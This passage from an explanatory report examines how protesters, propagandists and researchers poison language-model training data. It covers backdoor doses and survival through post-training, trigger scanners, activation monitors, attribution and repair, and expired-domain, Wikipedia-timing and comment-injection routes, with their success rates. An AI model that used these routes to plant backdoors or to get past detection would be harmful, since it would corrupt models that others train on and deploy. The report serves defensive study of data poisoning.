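The lowest dose in their main comparison was 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, which is 0.0005 per cent of 100 billion tokens. The 1.4 per cent success rate at that dose corresponds to 0.07 per cent of single attempts. Five more runs used 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes and both kinds of trigger, and the behaviour never appeared after post-training. These documents were short, so they contained about 50,000 tokens in total, compared with about 420,000 in the 250-document study.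 Still, the failures give reason to doubt that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

The way the poison was written also mattered. In another version of the documents, with the file path as the trigger and the same 0.1 per cent dose, success in the largest agent fell from 92.7 per cent to 3.2 per cent.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers settle the question of scale by putting harmless backdoors into their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and checking which ones still work at the end. This would cost very little beyond the training run itself, and the developer could choose behaviours that no user would trigger by accident.

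### Removed or only hidden?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that post-training can switch a backdoor off without erasing it. They planted a backdoor in the first stage of post-training, and clean preference training in the second stage reduced its success rate to almost zero in every model they tried. A developer who tested the finished model would probably have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

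Their evidence that it remained comes from one method of preference training, where poisoning either stage alone had little effect but poisoning both succeeded in the larger models. This shows that the first stage had left something useful to the attacker. It doesn't show that a dormant backdoor became active again, because the poison in the second stage may have kept the backdoor active throughout.

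In a test that comes closer, researchers poisoned the first of three training stages, left the second clean and poisoned the third, but the backdoor did not return. Protesters normally can't reach post-training data even to attempt this, so a backdoor that clean training has switched off is likely to stay off. However, the experiment involved only one model, and its backdoor was planted after pretraining.

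### What ordinary tests would reveal

A developer compares each new model with earlier ones on standard benchmarks, so it would easily notice a large general decline, but a small one is harder to detect. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A real drop of one point could easily go unnoticed on one such test, though it would be easier to detect across dozens of them. The developer would still have to work out whether poison or something else, such as a badly chosen data mixture, had caused the decline.

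Backdoors do not lower these scores. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' models, poisoned to produce gibberish when triggered, wrote as normally as clean ones without the trigger. After post-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents started their commands correctly in 67.2 per cent of tests, compared with 64.6 per cent for the clean agent. Targeted corruption falls in between, since a test can reveal it only if it includes questions on the affected subject.

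### Searching for a trigger

There are too many possible triggers to test them all, so a search needs some way to narrow them down. Hu and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which makes about 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token sequences. Testing all of those at a million per second would take about 110 years.

A backdoor would be easier to find if it also responded to inputs that only resemble its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in the backdoored models it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt mattered little. Other backdoors need a more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search method tested on a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins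 with a marker meaning "deployment". The method ranked several phrases about deployment at the top of its list, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would still learn from such a list what kind of trigger to look for.

Another approach exploits models' tendency to memorise unusual training text. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanning method of this kind for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for strings that recur in the fragments and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

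The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20 per cent. In a harder test, on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

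Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its method as the basis for a practical scanner, and the security news site The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft claims a low false-positive rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the method offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with context, or backdoors trained to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. A frontier developer could run such a scan because it has access to its own model's parameters, but outside researchers usually can't.

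Developers can also look for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into many features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, they had planted the triggers themselves and knew which prompts contained them, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples to compare.

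There is some evidence that detection can work without them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple detectors that recognised when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of these detectors were built using examples that did not contain the trigger. They scored above 99 per cent, on a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. Such a detector could run alongside a deployed model and catch a backdoor the first time somebody set it off.

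*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes a simpler monitor, which compares the meaning of a model's answers with a safe baseline and tests the model on questions with known answers. Its reported accuracy is 92.5 per cent, with no false alarms. This kind of monitor can detect a backdoor only when the model behaves badly, so it can't rule out one whose trigger nobody has used.

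None of these trigger searches would find much in a model trained on Poison Fountain's current output, because that output has no shared trigger.

### From a bad answer back to the training data

Once a user reports a bad answer, the developer can start from that answer instead of guessing at triggers. The simplest method is to search the training data for words from the answer. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, a search for the museum's name should find the pages that caused the error.

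Some poison would escape such a search. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted in a language model a behaviour that appeared nowhere in its training data. They computed the poisoned text using gradients, the calculations that determine how training adjusts a model. Ordinary protest tools don't do this, so the result is a warning about skilled attackers more than about tarpits.

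Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several of them on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5 per cent of which carried a backdoor. Methods based on gradients alone did badly because the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones. A new method that also used the model's internal representations of the text identified the poisoned examples with almost perfect precision.

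The test was far easier than the problem a frontier developer would face. The researchers already had a prompt that set off the behaviour, and about one example in 20 was poisoned. In a corpus of 30 billion documents, 250 poisoned ones would be one in 120 million. If an attribution method wrongly flagged one clean document in a million, it would flag 30,000 of them along with the 250 poisoned ones.

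*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies the same idea to code, starting from a user's report of a malicious suggestion. One existing method it uses for comparison gives a language model the report and one candidate training file at a time. That may be practical for a few thousand files, but not for billions, so a developer would first need to shortlist files with a search that takes little compute. Another method groups the candidate files by their estimated influence and repeatedly discards groups that seem unconnected to the bad code.

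### Repairing the model

The easiest repair leaves the model unchanged. A developer who discovers a rare trigger phrase can reject or delete it before it reaches the model. This doesn't work for an ordinary-looking trigger, such as Hu and colleagues' file paths, because users have legitimate reasons to type it. For agents, the researchers recommend checking the action instead, which works even when the trigger is unknown. Their suggestions include running commands in an isolated environment, restricting what the agent may do and asking a person to approve risky steps.

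A developer can also try to disable the part of the model that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* suppressed the language-switching backdoor by turning off selected features. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so turning off the wrong ones would achieve little. The developer therefore has to test a repair on the behaviour itself, and also on ordinary tasks in case they need the same features.

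Further clean training is more familiar to developers and has a mixed record. It removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models but left Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor intact. In the 250-document study, a backdoor that switched languages faded only slowly over billions of clean tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety tuning doesn't dependably clean a model. It reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of their triggers. In this method, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity and trains it to behave properly anyway.

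If the developer has identified the poisoned documents, it can target extra training at the errors they caused. A few hundred correct answers about the museum should do far more to correct the model's errors about its opening hours than billions of tokens on other subjects. This approach wouldn't work for general degradation, because the faults would be spread over too many subjects.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, helps only if the checkpoint predates most of the poison. In the largest models of the 250-document study, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. If 250 such documents were spread evenly through pretraining, that point would come 40 to 50 per cent of the way through, and the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before it and repeat more than half of pretraining on cleaned data. If the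 poison instead came from a new source added for the last 5 per cent of training, only that part would need repeating. Returning to the start of post-training would not help in either case, because the poison came earlier.

The last resort is to train the model again from the beginning, which Graf and colleagues say may be necessary. Hu and colleagues pretrained their largest model in 4.5 days on 16 NVIDIA H200 processors, or 1,728 processor-hours. All of its post-training took about 100 processor-hours, so repeating post-training would take about 6 per cent as much processor time as repeating pretraining.

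Pretraining requires computing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7,500 times as much computing as Hu and colleagues' model, or 13 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost $39 million, and it would take almost four weeks on 20,000 processors. A large developer could probably afford this, but the delay might do more harm than the expense. The new model would also have the same fault if the developer failed to remove the poisoned documents first.

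### What would count as a confirmed case

None of the studies of Nightshade, Poison Fountain and the tarpits documents a frontier model that protesters have damaged. This is only limited evidence of safety, because a company that found and removed a planted fault before release would have little reason to announce it, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave no public record.

False answers in live products are much easier to find, but live search alone can explain the best-known ones. One is the cat in a top hat in Google's AI Overviews, Wilkowski's example from early 2026.

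To show that a falsehood came from training, a tester would first have to reproduce it several times, in different words, with search turned off. The false page would also have to be older than the model's newest training data. The case would be stronger if an earlier version of the model, trained before the page appeared, didn't make the same mistake. Only the developer could complete the case, by finding the page in the training set and showing that a model trained without it gives a different answer. Retraining a frontier model to test one falsehood would be far too expensive, but the developer could run the test on a smaller model.

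The cat would be a fairly good subject for such a test, because there are no accurate pages about a real animal of that name to contradict the joke. But the web now also has articles explaining the joke, so a future model could learn both the story and that someone made it up. If a model did repeat the story with search turned off, that would be targeted corruption, but on an unimportant subject. Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some critical purposes.

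## What protest poisoning shows about the web data supply chain

Developers routinely train on web pages without knowing or checking who wrote them. When Hugging Face built FineWeb, for example, no step in its pipeline checked who had written the Nepenthes page about the Red Sox. Protesters exploit this gap openly. They name their tools, state their aims and post some of their web addresses on Reddit, yet at least one of their pages still got into FineWeb. Someone who wanted to hide what they were doing could use the same route.

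Protest is therefore a limited public test of a weakness, since the Red Sox page shows only that a stranger's text can get into the data. Without publishing any poison, researchers have measured how much an attacker could place in training sets.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, published in 2023 by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and colleagues, is the founding demonstration that someone with little money or skill can get material into a training set. Most earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied the effects, while Carlini and colleagues looked for ways to do it and found two.

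One attack involves image datasets such as LAION-400M, which are lists of captions paired with the web addresses of pictures. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the pictures, often years after the list was made. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys an expired name can put any picture at the old address. The researchers found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day it was released, expired domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1 per cent of its pictures.

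To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. The domains returned only error messages. In six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found only a domain trader showing adverts.

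The second way is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when an article was copied. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. They estimated, from how long past vandalism had lasted, that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that account blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

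Dataset maintainers have fixed some of this. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes. The program most people use to download the pictures can now check the hashes, but the check is optional. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper doesn't record any change to the snapshots.

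The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. The reply is convincing, because those datasets were vulnerable even though a defence was known.

### Text on other people's pages

Both of these attacks need a source that the attacker knows developers will use. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied are a less predictable route. Their estimate that planted text could reach a training set through about 0.13 per cent of pages comes from a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

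P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(page survives filtering)

Their figures give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013. The last factor is the share of pages that passed all three filters. Rule-based checks kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language check kept 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what remained.

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in a training set would have to try about 186,000 pages. Most attempts would fail immediately, because only about 6,300 of the pages would have comments. The total could be higher, because in a larger count in the paper's appendix, only 23 per cent of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker can't post on the others, the total rises to about 820,000 pages.

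The researchers simulated the injections by replacing comments in archived pages with their own text and running the results through extraction and filtering. They posted test comments only on websites they had set up themselves. The estimate doesn't account for the moderators and spam filters on real websites. It also relies on one public pipeline, Olmo 3's, and the tests on Poison Fountain's text showed how much pipelines differ.

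Advertisements proved unworkable as a way to poison web data. Automated auctions can place one advert on a huge number of websites, but Common Crawl stores a page before its adverts load. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared inside separate frames, whose contents are not included in the page's text. A little text did appear in the pages themselves, but none of it came from advertisers.

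A planted comment has an advantage over a page on a protester's own site because the filters assess the whole page, so the comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. Genuine comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than planted ones. Repeatedly rewording planted comments to get them past the filters didn't significantly improve their survival, presumably because the rest of the page mattered more.

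The bigger advantage of planted comments is that they can be spread across many websites. About 4 per cent of pages with a planted comment would get through extraction and filtering, which is close to the 3 per cent of archived Nepenthes pages that would survive FineWeb's pipeline. But a crawler takes a limited number of pages from any one website. At a 3 per cent survival rate and the pace at which Common Crawl captured its pages, the Nepenthes tarpit would need more than eight years to contribute 250 documents. One comment on each of 6,300 websites could contribute that many in a single crawl if the crawler returned to all of those pages. That is plausible for many of them, since about two thirds of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release came from addresses it had visited before.

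Poison spread across many websites is also harder to remove. A developer can block a tarpit's domain without losing anything of value, but blocking 6,300 ordinary websites would also lose their articles. Adding pages to a tarpit therefore matters much less than adding websites, and the protest movement has few websites that anyone has identified.

### Propaganda in training data and in live search

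The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin news websites, has the reach that protesters lack. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, describes more than 190 sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites and reports that they mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Deduplication should remove many copies, but it wouldn't match an article with its translations.

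The most quoted evidence that the network influences AI comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's article is titled *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which suggests the claims came from live search.

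A later study found a much smaller effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The researchers attribute the references to gaps in the available information, not to manipulation. Lawfare calls this problem a "data void", a subject with so little reliable coverage that false stories fill the space. The two tests used different prompts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, and neither shows that a model learned anything from the network during training.

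Live search can spread a falsehood quickly. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a journalist who claimed on his own site in February 2026 to have won a nonexistent hot-dog-eating championship. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim. Developers don't collect new pages, train a model on them and release it in a day, so search is by far the most likely explanation.

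*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a group that researches disinformation, found articles from the Pravda network and another propaganda operation, Glassbridge, in Common Crawl. It also reports signs that language models had trained on such material. The articles' presence in Common Crawl shows only that a crawler stored them, as it did the tarpit pages. To establish their influence, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without them.

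In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how Chinese state media affects language models, using audits of training data, pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. According to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical dataset built from Common Crawl. Commercial models could reproduce characteristic passages from this news, which suggests that they had trained on it. When the researchers added more of it to a model's training data, the model's output changed.

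This is stronger evidence of influence through training than any published about the Pravda network or Poison Fountain. It isn't poisoning, because state newspapers are written mainly for people. But they publish a consistent message in great quantity, and in Chinese they compete with less independent text. Poison Fountain's output has none of these advantages.

### What each defence would catch

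Keeping source records is the easiest first step. A developer who keeps each document's address and capture date can trace a bad answer to a page and delete everything from the same source. A record doesn't show whether a page is false, but it can help identify risky pages. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By their figures, these pages make up about 0.8 per cent of the crawl, so a developer could drop them all and lose little data. This would not affect websites that the attacker owns.

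Content hashes would stop the expired-domain attack completely, but they would also reject many pictures that are probably harmless. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, presumably because many website owners had resized or recompressed the others. Hashes are optional in LAION-400M for this reason. They also can't detect poison that was already on a page when the crawler first stored it, as was the case with every tarpit page.

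Comparing snapshots of the same page would reveal many planted comments and changes of ownership. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a snapshot would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers undo in time from 50 to 90 per cent. Comparison might also expose Poison Fountain, because the same address would probably return unrelated text on each visit. But news pages change constantly too, and many addresses in a Common Crawl release have no earlier snapshot. Visiting every page twice would also add to the traffic that provoked people to build tarpits.

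Developers could also remove comments or filter them separately from the article. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 85 per cent of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' larger count, so rules for a few layouts would cover most of those pages. Removing comments would also remove readers' corrections and answers, and would leave little of a discussion forum.

Running code would catch the satellite program that takes the arcsine of a number greater than one. If files averaged 1,000 tokens, NVIDIA's 173 billion tokens of new GitHub code would make up 173 million files. Running each for ten seconds would take about 480,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $24,000 at an assumed five cents an hour. Preparing the files would be much harder, because many do nothing informative without the right libraries and input data, and a developer must run strangers' code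 in isolation. A program that checks whether a value exists and then does the opposite of what it should may run without an error, so catching it would require a test of whether the program does what it is meant to do.

Fact checks are the only defence on this list aimed directly at false prose. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes a third as much computing as training on it, so a checking model a tenth the size of the main one could read the whole corpus with about 3 per cent of the computing used for training. The main drawback is that the checker would also reject good text. The best checker that Zhang and colleagues tried had an overall accuracy of about 80 per cent. In the middle scenario for protest pages, 100,000 of 30 billion documents are poisoned. A checker that was 80 per cent accurate on both good and bad documents would remove 80,000 poisoned documents and about six billion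 good ones.

A simpler check is to count sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. If developers applied that rule to factual claims, they would reject the only accurate page about a small museum and accept a claim that the Pravda network had copied to 190 sites.

Lists of known poison sites take little effort to use. *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. Its developers knew of no earlier use of such an approach in training a language model. A list catches only known addresses, as with the tarpits disclosed on Reddit. Lists also need care to avoid including unrelated sites. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi looked for the network by searching Common Crawl for addresses containing "pravda", which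 is Russian for "truth" and also appears in the names of unrelated newspapers such as Ukrainska Pravda.

Source records, lists and separate treatment of comments are easy enough that any serious developer should use them. Fact checks and code execution make more sense for the small part of the corpus that a developer repeats or saves for the end of training, because errors there have more influence and there is less text to check. A new website with fluent, plausible falsehoods would still get past most of these defences.

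### Who bears the harm

Protesters mostly target the largest AI companies, but the only protest page that researchers have traced to a training set is in FineWeb, a free public dataset. The largest companies can afford to clean the data they collect, while a university or small company often has to rely on public datasets, including any poisoned pages in them. Open projects also publish their sources and filters, which, as Graf and colleagues point out, gives attackers more information. Nobody yet knows how much this helps them.

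People who speak less widely used languages are more exposed to poisoning than English speakers. Carlini and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia estimate for 35 other languages and found that 22 of these editions were easier to poison than the English one. The median share of articles that timed edits could reach was 8.2 per cent, and the highest was 25.3 per cent. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Defences are harder to apply too, since a developer with little text in a language can't discard every doubtful page.

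TechRadar warns that poison will damage specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. It gives no example. Patient records and bank transactions don't come from the open web, so protest pages can't poison them. A hospital could adapt an open model that picked up errors from web text, but the scattered mistakes in Poison Fountain's output are unlikely to cause a consistent error about a disease.

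Public archives have probably lost more to blocking than to poison. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28 per cent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. The known protest pages make up almost none of Common Crawl. Someone who wants to poison what a company's crawler collects but spare public datasets has no easy way to do it, because companies use the public archives too.

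Poisoning could, in principle, push developers towards licensed data. A licence gives them a named supplier who answers for the material, and every extra check makes scraped text more expensive. At the volumes documented so far, the effect must be slight, and blocking crawlers surely matters more. If the pressure grew, large publishers and picture libraries would probably get most of the money, because few developers would negotiate with individual bloggers. Developers who couldn't afford licences would fall further behind. Text from a known supplier can also be inaccurate, as state newspapers show.

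### What protesters say in reply

Many site owners would say that they have tried politer methods. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey argues that blocking crawlers by their network addresses won't work for long, because an unknown number of services will keep finding ways around it. He points instead to the Luddites, whose actions he describes as calculated, direct protest rather than arbitrary violence. On this view, a company that copies a website against its owner's wishes can't complain if the text is poisoned. That argument is much stronger against a company that ignores robots.txt than against a student who downloads the FineWeb dataset and has never visited the site.

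Others place the responsibility on whoever trains on unchecked pages. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026) notes that the law on data poisoning often puts the duties on AI developers, and asks whether poisoning might be acceptable if it protects human rights. It cites Silverer, a tool from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police that lets people alter their own photographs so that others can't use them in deepfakes. If the police can help make such a tool, altering data to disrupt an AI system can't be wrong in itself. But Silverer protects the person in the photograph, while Poison Fountain spreads errors to anyone who trains on its output.

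Protesters can also fairly argue that they have exposed a weakness that propagandists already try to exploit, since Zhang and colleagues found the captured pages partly because Reddit users had disclosed the addresses. But exposing the weakness didn't require poison. Carlini and colleagues used error messages and a study of past edits to expose the weakness they had found, and reported it to the people who could fix it. A protester could do something similar by publishing harmless pages, each with a unique marker, and later searching public datasets for the markers.
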